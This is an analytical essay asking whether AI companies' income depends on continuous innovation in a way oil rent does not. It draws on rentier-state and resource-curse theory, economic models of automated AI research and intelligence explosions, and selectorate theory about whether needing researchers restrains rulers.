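# Does AI income depend on continuous innovation in a way that oil income does not?

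## Oil income, AI income and whom a ruler depends on

Some governments live mainly on money from oil. A small workforce produces the oil, foreign buyers pay for it, and most citizens have little to do with it. Political scientists have argued since the 1970s that such governments answer less to their people than governments that live on taxes. Several recent writers extend the argument to artificial intelligence. They argue that if AI systems come to do most paid work, the companies that own them, and the states that tax those companies, could also do without the people. The comparison seems weak in one respect, because oil doesn't have to be invented, while AI companies have so far earned their income by quickly releasing one new model after another, which takes scarce and highly skilled researchers. If that continues, the owners of AI will still need to keep those researchers content.

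### Rent and the rentier state

The money at stake is what economists call rent, the income from owning or controlling something scarce beyond what it takes to keep that thing in use. Suppose a barrel of oil sells for $70 and costs $20 to pump and ship, including a normal return for investors. The other $50 is rent. The owner receives it for controlling the field and would keep pumping at a much lower price.

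A rentier state gets most of its income from rents rather than from taxing its people's work. The modern use of the term comes from scholars of the Middle East. Ross (2001) recounts in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* that Hussein Mahdavy applied it in 1970 to states that receive substantial rents from abroad. Hazem Beblawi later added the conditions that the state itself collects the rents and that "only a few are engaged in the generation of this rent". Ross points out that the term also covers many exporters of other minerals but not exporters of crops, because farming seldom yields rent, pays private growers first, and employs far more people for the same value of exports. On this account, oil is so convenient for a ruler partly because producing it takes few people.

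Oil money can weaken accountability by reducing a ruler's need for taxes. A government without oil has to raise money from its people's work and trade. People can hide their income or refuse to pay, so the ruler needs some cooperation and has to offer something in return, such as a say in how the money is spent. Historians have explained the growth of representation in early modern England and France this way, as a response to kings who wanted more tax. A ruler with enough oil can tax lightly or not at all, so the public has less reason to demand an account and less tax to withhold if it gets none. Ross calls this the taxation effect. Oil revenue can also pay for patronage, which reduces the public's desire for change, and for larger security forces, which make it dangerous to call for change.

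Some country studies fit the theory. Jill Crystal found that the discovery of oil made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to their merchants, and Laurie Brand traced pressure for representation in Jordan to a fall in foreign aid and remittances in the 1980s. John Waterbury, whom Ross also cites, was not persuaded, arguing that heavy taxes in the Middle East had set off revolts but had never led to pressure for democracy.

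Weak accountability is part of the resource curse, the disputed finding that resource-rich countries tend to have worse government or slower growth than similar countries. Adam Smith warned lawgivers against the search for gold and silver mines as early as 1776. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) concluded that there was robust evidence that petroleum helps authoritarian governments last, though scholars disagreed about why. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, suggest that the political curse may hold only in particular periods or places.

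### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) apply this reasoning to AI in *The Intelligence Curse*. They give two reasons why states and companies look after ordinary people: people provide taxes or profits, and they affect whether the powerful stay in power, by voting or threatening revolt. A modern state builds schools and courts in large part because educated workers with secure property earn more and so pay more tax. A rentier state mostly lacks this financial reason to look after its people.

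If AI could do most jobs better and more cheaply than people can, companies would stop hiring. States would draw their revenue from the companies that make and use AI, and would no longer recover the money they spent on schooling or welfare. Drago and Laine call the resulting loss of any incentive to invest in people the intelligence curse. They suggest that one warning sign would be a rich country's revenue coming to look more like that of Norway or Saudi Arabia, with AI in place of oil. Oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, whereas corporate taxes made up 11.5% in the average country in the OECD, a club of mostly rich states, in 2022.

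Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a possible future in which productivity, innovation and military power no longer depend on population size, so elites lose their reason to support public education. *Position* (2026) argues that governments should tax the units of text that AI models process, and should pass these taxes early, while they still have an incentive to care for citizens.

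Drago and Laine acknowledge that none of this makes neglect inevitable. Norway was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and its people have benefited greatly. They also discuss Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource rents per person. Between 1971 and 2010, Oman cut deaths of young children from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while Equatorial Guinea cut them only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute generosity like Oman's to rulers' fear of revolt. Drago and Laine answer that a ruler can take back benefits granted out of fear, and that advanced AI would make revolts easier to detect and put down. The political result therefore depends on whom a ruler has to fear as well as on whom a ruler needs for money, and AI could weaken both restraints.

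Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse. They argue that AI will keep improving and that AI and robots would take over work throughout the economy, the army and the civil service, whereas oil only gives a government another source of income, which people still have to manage. They also argue that AI cannot run out as oil can. Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop its people's abilities in preparation for life after oil, but the owner of labour-replacing AI would have much less reason to do so.

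These two claims are slightly in tension. An oil field keeps producing income without improving. If AI earns income because it keeps improving, that income lasts only as long as someone or something keeps improving it. Drago and Laine give an example in which people do this work. They describe Silicon Valley's salaries, stock options, free restaurant-quality meals and company laundry as the price firms pay for skills they desperately need, and they say explicitly that these employees have bargaining power. A footnote adds that this was true at least until AI became good at programming.

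### The objection from innovation

The objection is that an AI company cannot stop innovating and live on rent. An oil field exists before anyone discovers it. Finding and draining it takes skill, but the owner of a known reserve can estimate how much oil it holds, and a discovery elsewhere may lower the price of that oil without making it useless. Researchers have to invent a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and customers can drop it once a competitor offers something better or cheaper. The owner's real asset is its technical lead, the margin by which its models are better or cheaper than those its customers could switch to.

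Oil is also more closely tied to a place than AI is. In the twentieth century, foreign oil companies had to make contracts with whichever government controlled the land where the oil was. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, observe that AI companies, by contrast, offer to develop the resource themselves, and that the industry presents AI as something any country can "grow". A government with an oil field owns something that cannot leave, whereas a government that hosts an AI company can easily lose the company's people and know-how, even though its data centres are hard to move.

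New ideas enter an AI company's business first through research, where staff propose changes to how a model learns and test them in experiments. Many of these experiments fail, and they use large amounts of computing power ("compute"). The company then trains a finished model by running its best method at full scale. Customers pay for the model by subscription or by the amount they use, and every answer they receive takes more compute. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, divide the cost of running OpenAI's products into compute for serving users (both paying and free), staff, marketing, and legal and office costs. Research and training for new models are additional costs.

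Revenue minus the cost of the compute used to serve customers is roughly the company's gross profit, which resembles an oil producer's margin over the cost of pumping. How much of that profit is rent is harder to determine, because it depends on whether the company needs ongoing research to keep its customers. If it could dismiss its researchers without losing customers, most of what remained after staff and office costs would be rent. If customers would leave soon after the research stopped, research is a cost of maintaining the income, and only the money left after paying for it is rent.

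Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, have both suggested that each model earns back its own development cost even while the company loses money. The blog post *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes an invented example of that reasoning, in which each model goes on sale the year after its training:

| Year | Revenue from the current model | Cost of training the next model | Company's result |
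|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none | $100 million | loss of $100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | loss of $800 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | loss of $8 billion |

Every model in the table brings in twice what it cost to train, but the company's loss grows each year. In 2025 the company could have kept its $2 billion in revenue and not spent $10 billion on training a new model. If customers had kept paying $2 billion a year for the old model, the company would have owned something quite like an oil field. The objection amounts to a prediction that customers would not have kept paying for the old model.

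The example makes AI companies look better off than they are, because it ignores the cost of serving customers and assumes each model sells for a full year. Sevilla and colleagues doubt that OpenAI's GPT-5 earned back its development cost in its four months as the company's flagship. They compare frontier models to "rapidly-depreciating infrastructure", which has to earn back its cost before a rival or a successor makes it obsolete.

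A company's income from AI can fall without the state's income falling. One company may lose its customers to another while total spending on AI keeps rising, and a state that can tax both companies, or the firms that use their models, loses nothing. Carvalho makes a similar distinction, arguing that how far a few AI companies come to dominate the economy depends on how easily and cheaply others can catch up, but that the break in mutual dependence between elites and workers does not. So even strong evidence that individual models lose their value quickly would count for less against a worry about governments than against a forecast of one company's profits.

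### Three questions behind the objection

People who raise the objection usually treat three separate questions as one: whether AI income fades without new ideas, whether people must supply those ideas, and whether needing those people gives them, or anyone else, political power.

The second and third questions would hardly arise if customers kept the same model for decades. But even if AI income depends on innovation, the second question remains open. A government might live on the profits of a single AI company whose customers leave within months whenever a rival releases something better. Its income would then depend on innovation. Yet if the company's own AI systems proposed the experiments, ran them, judged the results and so produced each new model, the government would need a constant supply of ideas but no human researchers. Drago and Laine have something close to this in mind, since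 AI that replaces nearly all labour would also replace researchers. The objection is strongest before that point, or if research turns out to be among the last jobs to be automated.

Suppose instead that the AI systems are not good enough and the company must employ five hundred human researchers. The government recruits them abroad on short contracts, pays them millions, and sends home anyone who takes an interest in local politics. Human ideas are now indispensable, but the ten million citizens are no more necessary than before. In the letter *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng describes a similar arrangement in an oil state, where a ruler can hire foreign contractors to extract the oil and spend the proceeds on security forces.

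Researchers whom the government could not replace might demand more than money, such as free elections or a right to refuse to build surveillance tools. But they might equally take the money. Nothing in their position obliges them to bargain for anyone else, and the free meals and laundry service in Drago and Laine's example were for employees.

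## Economic theory on how long income lasts and what renews it

An oil field and an AI model both earn less over time if their owners do nothing, so one owner drills new wells and the other brings out new models. A small equation covers both cases:

growth rate of income = g − δ

Here δ (delta) is the rate at which income would fall if the owner added nothing, and g is the rate at which the owner's additions raise it. An endowment, a source of income that keeps paying its owner without new ideas, has a low δ, so the income lasts for many years even if g is zero.

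### When the owner stops investing

Suppose an oil field and an AI model each earn $100 billion a year, and both owners stop investing on the same day. If the field's output falls by 8% a year and the oil price stays constant, the field's annual income falls to $92 billion after one year and to $50 billion after a little over eight years.

One could try to estimate δ for the AI model from prices. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of AI ability has been falling about 13-fold a year. An income that fell at that rate would halve in about three months.

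A technical lead might also last much longer than that. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026) models two rival blocs of countries in which the follower learns from the leader, so the technology gap between them shrinks in proportion to its size. At the paper's illustrative rate of 0.14 a year, the gap halves in about five years. Income that fell at that rate would decline not much faster than the oil field's.

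| Years after investment stops | Oil field, falling 8% a year | Lead that halves every five years | Income falling 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| 1 | $92 billion | $87 billion | $7.7 billion |
| 5 | $66 billion | $50 billion | $270,000 |
| 10 | $43 billion | $25 billion | 73 cents |
| All future income added up | $1.2 trillion | $720 billion | $39 billion |

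The last column cannot be a revenue forecast, as the 73 cents shows. Income is price times quantity, and people use more AI as it gets cheaper. If they used 13 times as much at a thirteenth of the price, revenue would not change, and if they used five times as much, it would fall by 62%. A seller's own price also doesn't have to follow the market price for a fixed level of performance. Some customers have built products around a particular model and are slow to switch, and a company can withdraw an old model and charge the same for a better one. The cost of serving customers may also be falling, in which case profit falls by less than the price does. The 13-fold figure does suggest how soon the customers of a company that stopped innovating could find the same performance elsewhere for much less.

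A better version of the model is therefore based on the company's lead. Let A be the level of the company's technology and B the level of the best alternative its customers could switch to, and suppose that income is proportional to A/B. Then g is the growth rate of A, and δ is the growth rate of B. This assumption is generous to the company, since its rent could vanish once B caught up with A. An AI company's δ depends on its competitors, whereas an oil field's δ depends mostly on geology and on how fast the owner pumps. An AI company with no serious competitors could have a low δ, and so something close to an endowment, even if the technology in its field were advancing very fast.

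### Ideas get harder to find

Most AI companies do have serious competitors, and to hold their income steady they need g to match δ. Economists describe where g comes from with an idea production function, an equation relating the flow of new ideas to research effort and to the ideas already found. The usual form goes back to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · R^λ

The left side is how much technology improves in a year. R is research effort, which can be thought of as the number of researchers, and θ (theta) is a constant for how productive they are. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers add. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. It is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) measures how past ideas affect the search for new ones. A positive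 φ means that existing knowledge helps, for example by giving researchers better tools, and a negative φ means that the easy ideas were found first, so each new one takes more work.

Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate:

g = θ · A^(φ−1) · R^λ

If φ is below 1, a research staff of constant size produces ever slower growth. Nicholas Bloom and co-authors found this pattern across many industries in a 2020 study of whether ideas are getting harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as showing that φ is well below 1 in fields from agriculture to semiconductors, and that steady growth has required an ever-larger research effort.

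Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use the economy-wide values from Bloom's study, λ = 1 and φ = −2. With those values, each doubling of the level of technology, A, cuts the growth rate that a given number of researchers can produce to an eighth. To keep technology growing by 1% a year, research effort has to grow by 3% a year. Kenny (2023), in *The Ultimate Resource is Peaking*, suggests that research gets harder partly because researchers take longer to learn what others already know, need more collaborators to get past it, and are older on average than they used to be.

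AI research has also used up easy ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the examples of removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Each brought a large gain that nobody can repeat. AI companies have kept up their pace of progress by hiring, and Tadepalli cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, a company of 1,000 people would employ about four million after ten years.

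The strongest form of the objection from innovation is that an AI company seems to need more researchers every year just to keep its lead, while an oil field of the same value needs a fairly constant crew.

### When AI supplies the research effort

The argument assumes that R consists of people. Suppose instead that the company has automated its research, and that AI systems do all of it as well as people can. The amount of research effort then depends on how many AI researchers the company can run at once. That is its compute, C, multiplied by how much research each unit of compute can do. If A measures this efficiency, then R = A · C, and twice the efficiency gives twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting this into the idea production function gives:

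dA/dt = θ · C^λ · A^(λ+φ)

g = θ · C^λ · A^(λ+φ−1)

Better technology now adds to the research effort as well as making new ideas harder to find. If λ + φ is greater than 1, the first effect is larger, and growth speeds up as A rises even if nobody buys more chips. If the sum is less than 1, growth slows. Ord (2026) gives the same derivation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* and notes that it covers growth in the quantity of AI labour but not gains in the intelligence of each AI system.

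The next table compares three cases, all with λ = 0.6. The values are invented, and each entry shows the growth rate as a share of its starting value.

| Who does the research | φ | After A doubles | After A rises about a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant human staff | 0.2 | 57% | 0.4% |
| AI on constant compute, λ + φ = 0.8 | 0.2 | 87% | 25% |
| AI on constant compute, λ + φ = 1.2 | 0.6 | 115% | 400% |

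Progress can slow even when AI does all the research, as the middle row shows. Cunningham and colleagues also argue that full automation is not enough to make progress accelerate. This contradicts the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion once machines could design better machines.

Even in the third row, growth cannot continue as the equation implies, with A reaching infinity in a finite time. Ord traces this result to an unrealistic assumption about how long each round of improvement takes. An AI system has to design its successor, which must then undergo training and testing before it can design the next one. For A to reach infinity by a certain date, the time per round would have to shrink towards zero. Ord expects very fast growth to end when companies can't shorten the rounds any further.

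### Renewal without acceleration

Most of this literature is about whether an intelligence explosion will happen, but whether AI income lasts depends on a weaker condition. A self-renewing endowment is a source of income that produces the new ideas it needs without human researchers. This only requires automated research to keep g at or above δ. The research can slow down every year as long as rivals' research slows down too, which it probably will if they are all searching for the same increasingly difficult ideas.

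A company can also offset the slowdown by buying compute. If C grows at a constant rate c, and λ + φ is below 1, the growth of technology settles at:

g = λ · c / (1 − λ − φ)

With λ = 0.6 and φ = 0.2, g is three times c. A company that added compute at 20% a year would therefore improve its technology at a steady 60% a year, without researchers, for as long as it could keep buying more chips. Those chips would replace the endless new recruits in the earlier example.

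In Sytsma's model, too, a leading bloc that reinvests its income in hardware can pull further ahead of its rival without an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues include a similar loop, in which better AI earns more revenue and the revenue pays for more compute. But buying chips to defend a lead reduces the rent, just as spending on research does. A company might stop needing researchers and still spend nearly everything it earned on compute. Its income would then renew itself but leave little for its owners or for a government that taxed its profits.

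Progress can also accelerate while people are still needed for research. In Tadepalli's model, AI does a growing share of research tasks but never all of them, and progress can still explode if the share left to people shrinks fast enough. An intelligence explosion would therefore not necessarily mean that an AI company could do without its researchers.

### Limits from compute and experiments

The equation R = A · C counts only the thinking that goes into research and leaves out the compute that experiments use. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how well more of one input can make up for less of another. At σ = 0, the inputs are needed in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. When σ is above 1, plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

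Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when progress accelerates at a company whose compute does not grow. If σ is above 1, the condition is still λ + φ > 1. If σ is below 1, extra AI researchers soon run out of compute for their experiments, and progress accelerates only if φ alone is greater than 1. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because even a constant staff of human researchers could then set off an intelligence explosion.

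There are reasonable arguments for either value. Additional clever researchers could design experiments more carefully, run more of them at small scale, and drop bad ideas before spending much on them. Sceptics reply that someone eventually has to test an idea at close to full scale.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected figures on staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. If companies responded by using much more compute per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes. This approach gave a σ of 2.58, well above 1.

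In a second version, the useful input is the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its best models. These experiments have become more expensive as the models have grown. This version gives an estimate for σ of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. Depending on the version, the same 27 observations imply either that compute would hardly hold AI researchers back or that it would stop them almost completely.

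The data cannot show which of the two is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company, in every year, used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same year, that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. The two figures may rest on different definitions of training. The later paper, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls their 2025 findings inconclusive.

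Suppose the pessimistic answer is right and research effort can grow only as fast as compute. The formula for steady growth becomes g = λ · c / (1 − φ). With the earlier values of λ and φ, a company adding compute at 20% a year would improve its technology at 15% a year, compared with 60% under the earlier formula. It might do even worse if it used the new chips to train larger models, because each experiment would then need more compute. But its rivals would have the same problem, so δ would fall too, and the company with the most compute would tend to keep its lead. So although a shortage of compute is a good reason to doubt an explosion, it does little to show that AI companies will go on needing people.

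The need for physical experiments is a similar limit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives thinking a weight of 0.7 in research effort, and physical work and equipment 0.3. The 0.7 comes from labour's share of spending on research and development. With these weights, a hundredfold increase in thinking without new laboratories gives about 25 times as much research effort. The condition for acceleration becomes 0.7λ + φ > 1, which the values in the third row of the table above would only just meet, at 1.02.

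That formula sets no limit on what more intelligence can achieve, but Kording and Marinescu (2025) argue in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* that there is one. Physical work and intelligence complement each other in their model, so the gains from more intelligence level off if machines, buildings and manual labor do not increase with it. The model covers the output of the whole economy, and they take its value of σ from studies of manufacturing, so it is only weak evidence about research. The limit probably matters less for improving AI software, where most experiments run on chips, than for an AI company that hopes to earn its money from new drugs or materials.

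### When a tenth of the work stays human

Now suppose that compute and laboratories are plentiful, and that AI can do 90% of AI research but not the last 10%. Perhaps only people can judge which results are worth following up. A project that used to take 100 days then includes 10 days of work that only people can do. If AI does the rest ten times as fast as people did, the project takes 19 days. If AI does it a hundred times as fast, the project takes 10.9 days. Even if AI finishes its part instantly, the project still takes 10 days, so research is at most ten times as fast as before.

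Those 10 days matter more as everything else speeds up. A ten-day strike by the people who did that work would once have lost the company a tenth of a project, but after automation it would lose a whole one. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls such tasks weak links because they limit the whole process, and gives the example that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly while people still have to choose which matrix. In a talk on the same work, Jones notes that bottlenecks are scarce and so earn high returns. Automating 75% of a job's tasks may raise the wages of those who do it, as seems to have happened with radiologists, while automating all of them lowers wages. By this logic, the value of the remaining researchers would rise until AI could do the last task, and then collapse.

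High returns also require that few others can do the work. A company might need a human signature on every experiment but not need any particular person to give it. A company that kept its old pace would need only 50 of its 500 staff. It would want to keep all 500 on the remaining human tasks only if its rivals had also sped up or it hoped to get ahead of them.

The tenfold ceiling rests on the assumption that nothing can make up for the human tasks, which is σ = 0 applied to tasks. Tadepalli gives a general formula. If a share h of research tasks is open only to people, the largest possible speed-up is (1/h)^(1/(1−σ)). Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3 for tasks across the economy, and Tadepalli's main estimate uses 0.61. The formula then gives these ceilings:

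| Share of tasks only people can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times | 27 times | 370 times |
| 5% | 20 times | 72 times | 2,200 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 720 times | 134,000 times |

With 10% of tasks left to people, the ceiling could be 10-fold or 370-fold, depending on σ, which nobody has measured well for AI research. All these figures also assume that everyone whose tasks are automated can move to the remaining ones. If they lack the skill, the ceilings are much lower. Jones and Tonetti consider an economy in which AI never automates 5% of tasks. If σ = 0.3 and workers stay in their current tasks, unlimited productivity in the other 95% raises output only about 3.6-fold. Growth in that economy eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at the last 5%.

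### Current estimates

Researchers often combine λ and φ into a single number, r = λ/(1 − φ), which is how many times AI's efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. If φ is below 1, r exceeds 1 exactly when λ + φ does. The values that Jones and Tonetti take from Bloom's study give an r of one third, so automated research would soon slow down if AI were like the rest of the economy.

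Estimates for software are higher. Tadepalli lists several, including two from the research group Forethought (one by Eth and Davidson, one by Davidson and Houlden) and three from researchers at Epoch AI (one by Erdil and co-authors, two by Ho and Whitfill).

| Estimate | Kind of software | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | several fields | none given | 1 to 4 |
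| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and co-authors, 2024 | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below 1. The estimates also come from years when people did the research and compute grew quickly, so they may not apply to AI researchers working with a constant supply of chips.

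Tadepalli goes further and allows for partial automation. An explosion then requires AI both to become efficient fast enough (r in the table) and to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. Each rate needs to reach 1. The first barely does, at 1.07, while the second looks comfortable at 3.45. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values and got an explosion in 49% of them, but warns that this is not a probability. Almost half of the uncertainty came from how fast AI is becoming more efficient. The calculation deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so anyone who accepts Whitfill and Wu's second estimate should put the chance of an explosion well below 49%.

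Cunningham and colleagues use a different method and reach a less favourable result. They measure AI ability with an index published by Epoch AI and multiply three numbers, whose product must exceed 1 for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They estimate the return to research at about 1 and the response of AI ability to better algorithms at about 6.5. The third number is how much one more point on the index raises research productivity, which would have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that this number has been roughly 9% since coding agents arrived and is rising. The product is therefore about 0.6.

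A product of 0.6 is too small for an explosion, but it still speeds up research considerably because part of each improvement goes into producing the next. If the three numbers stayed constant, long-run progress would be about 2.4 times as fast as the same growth in staff and chips would bring without the feedback. A company with such a loop could stay well ahead of one without it, but it would still depend on growth in its staff or compute. The calculation does not show how far staff and compute could replace each other.

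Jones is on the more sceptical side of the dispute. He argues that growth will speed up only once AI takes over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. Jones and Tonetti simulate an American economy in which automation speeds up the search for ideas, and new ideas speed up automation. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to automate as quickly as the computer industry did, income explodes, but not until around 2060, and only if AI can eventually do every essential task. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously they take such bottlenecks.

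These simulations cover the whole economy, from kindergartens to electrical wiring, while AI research is a much narrower activity. A company could automate its research long before the rest of the economy had got rid of its weak links. The slow pace that Jones and Tonetti find is therefore weaker evidence about the company's income than about national growth.

### If every rival automates too

An AI company that automated its research would be in a strong position while its rivals still relied on people, but there is little reason to expect that to last. If the rivals can build or buy similar AI researchers, their technology follows the same equation as the leader's, and δ rises along with g.

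If two companies have equal compute, one is six months behind, and neither learns anything from the other, the follower stays exactly six months behind, because it passes through the same levels of technology at the same speed. The size of the technology gap created by that delay depends on λ + φ. If λ + φ is above 1, progress keeps accelerating and the gap grows, which Ord mentions as one reason to fear that the winner would take all. If λ + φ is below 1, progress slows and the gap closes. With λ + φ = 0.8, a leader whose technology was twice as good as its rival's would be improving 13% more slowly than the rival.

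So a leader could ignore the condition for acceleration while its rivals used human researchers, but the condition becomes important once those rivals have automated their research. Unequal compute would also preserve a lead. In the same example, a company with twice its rival's compute would end up with eight times the rival's level of technology. Copying tends to erode a lead, because staff change jobs, papers circulate, and companies can study the models their competitors sell. In Sytsma's model, even a lead that partly reinforces itself can fade if knowledge reaches the follower quickly enough.

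Progress in AI research can also fail to raise income if AI gets better at the wrong things. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow ability to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that customers pay for. The narrow ability is easier to train because a computer can check the results. A company's AI might therefore keep getting better at making AI more efficient without becoming much more useful to a hospital or a law firm.

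Suppose, finally, that two companies have equal compute, no secrets from each other and no human researchers, and each releases a better model every month. Customers can always threaten to switch, so prices fall towards the cost of the compute that serves them. The technology keeps improving without human researchers, but neither company earns any rent from a technical lead. Any remaining rent is likely to go to the owners of inputs that are still scarce, such as advanced chips or electricity, and a government that wanted a share would have to tax it there.

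## Political theory on whether needing researchers restrains a ruler

As long as an AI company needs people to do its research, a ruler who depends on the company's income has to offer the researchers something to keep them working. Whether anyone else benefits depends on what the researchers want and whether the ruler can give it to them alone.

Selectorate theory is the best-known theory of what rulers give to the people they depend on. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, assume that rulers want first to stay in power and second to control as much money as possible. They divide a country into four nested groups. The largest is everyone who lives there. The next is the selectorate, who have a real say in choosing the ruler and some chance of joining the third group, the winning coalition. The winning coalition is the people whose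 support the ruler must keep, and the fourth group is the ruler.

The ruler collects revenue, spends part of it on the coalition's loyalty, and keeps the rest. Private goods, such as cash, contracts or a licence to take bribes, go only to coalition members. Public goods, such as honest courts or a free press, benefit everyone, including people whose support the ruler doesn't need.

### Cash for a few, public goods for many

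A ruler who needs only 5,000 researchers can make them rich by paying them $2 million each, which costs $10 billion. Giving 300 million citizens $1,000 each would cost $300 billion, thirty times as much.

A ruler who needed many supporters would look for a cheaper way to reward them than cheques. Suppose the same $10 billion could instead pay for clean water and honest courts, worth $500 a year to every resident. The next table shows what each supporter gains from either use of the money.

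| Supporters the ruler needs | $10 billion shared out as cash | $10 billion spent on water and courts |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $2 million each | $500 each |
| 2.5 million | $4,000 each | $500 each |
| 20 million | $500 each | $500 each |
| 150 million | $67 each | $500 each |

With fewer than 20 million supporters, cash buys more loyalty than the project does, so a ruler who depends on 5,000 researchers would turn down a project worth $150 billion to the country as a whole. The switch from private goods, such as cash, to public goods is more gradual in the theory than these figures make it look. Each further dollar spent on either is worth less than the last, so rulers always provide some of both. In a talk on the theory, Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022), Bueno de Mesquita also describes the shift as gradual, because private goods become expensive as more people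 have to receive them.

### How much researchers could demand

The theory also predicts the size of the payment. A rival who wants to replace the ruler can offer the coalition everything in the treasury this year, but can't credibly promise to keep them on afterwards. Once in power, the rival will pick a new coalition from the whole selectorate. If the coalition has W members and the selectorate has S, a supporter who defects has only a W/S chance of a place in the new one. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* concludes that a large selectorate makes supporters afraid of exclusion, so the ruler can pay them less to stay loyal.

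Researchers fit this reasoning if S is the number of people able to do the work and W is the number the ruler needs. Suppose that income is R a year, that there are no public goods, and that supporters value a dollar next year at β times a dollar today. A supporter who stays gets z every year. One who defects gets an equal share of the whole income once, and afterwards has a W/S chance of z each year. The ruler has to pay at least the z that makes these equal:

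z/(1 − β) = R/W + (W/S) · βz/(1 − β)

share of income paid to supporters = Wz/R = (1 − β)/(1 − β · W/S)

With β = 0.9, an income of $100 billion and a need for 5,000 researchers, this gives:

| People able to do the research | Share of income the researchers get | Pay per researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 10% | $2.0 million |
| 50,000 | 11% | $2.2 million |
| 10,000 | 18% | $3.6 million |
| 5,000 | 100% | $20 million |

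Researchers gain little from being scarce until the ruler needs nearly all of them, and then they can demand all of the rent. In the last row, the rent goes to the researchers instead of the ruler, and the other 300 million people still get nothing.

A ruler's advantage over a rival comes from supporters' confidence that they will keep their places under that ruler. In *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024), supporters who are as unsure of the present leader as of the challenger can demand at least what the challenger offers. Researchers who expect AI to replace them in two years might be in that position, because a promise of high pay for decades is worth little to them and they would want the money now.

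### Two ways of depending on people

Selectorate theory was built for people who can remove a ruler, and researchers may only be able to make the ruler poorer. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's equation for government revenue deals with this second kind of dependence:

revenue = free resources + (taxpayers × tax rate × output per person)

Free resources, such as oil rents and foreign aid, are income that does not depend on citizens' willingness to work. Public goods raise output per person, which gives a ruler who relies on taxes the financial reason Drago and Laine describe for looking after people.

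AI income that depends on human researchers falls somewhere between the two terms, because it requires willing work, but from very few people. If researchers do worse research without free speech, a ruler who abolishes free speech loses money. That would restrain the ruler, as long as the ruler can't give free speech to researchers and deny it to everyone else.

In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, freedom of assembly, free speech and a free press make people more productive, but also make a revolt more likely to succeed. A ruler who fears revolt can either improve people's lives so that they don't want to rebel, or remove the freedoms that help them organise. Removing freedoms becomes more attractive when the ruler has more income that doesn't depend on the population's work, such as oil rents or aid. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith report that the data fit this. Under revolutionary pressure,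 governments with such income cut public goods and tended to become more authoritarian, while governments without it provided more public goods and became more democratic.

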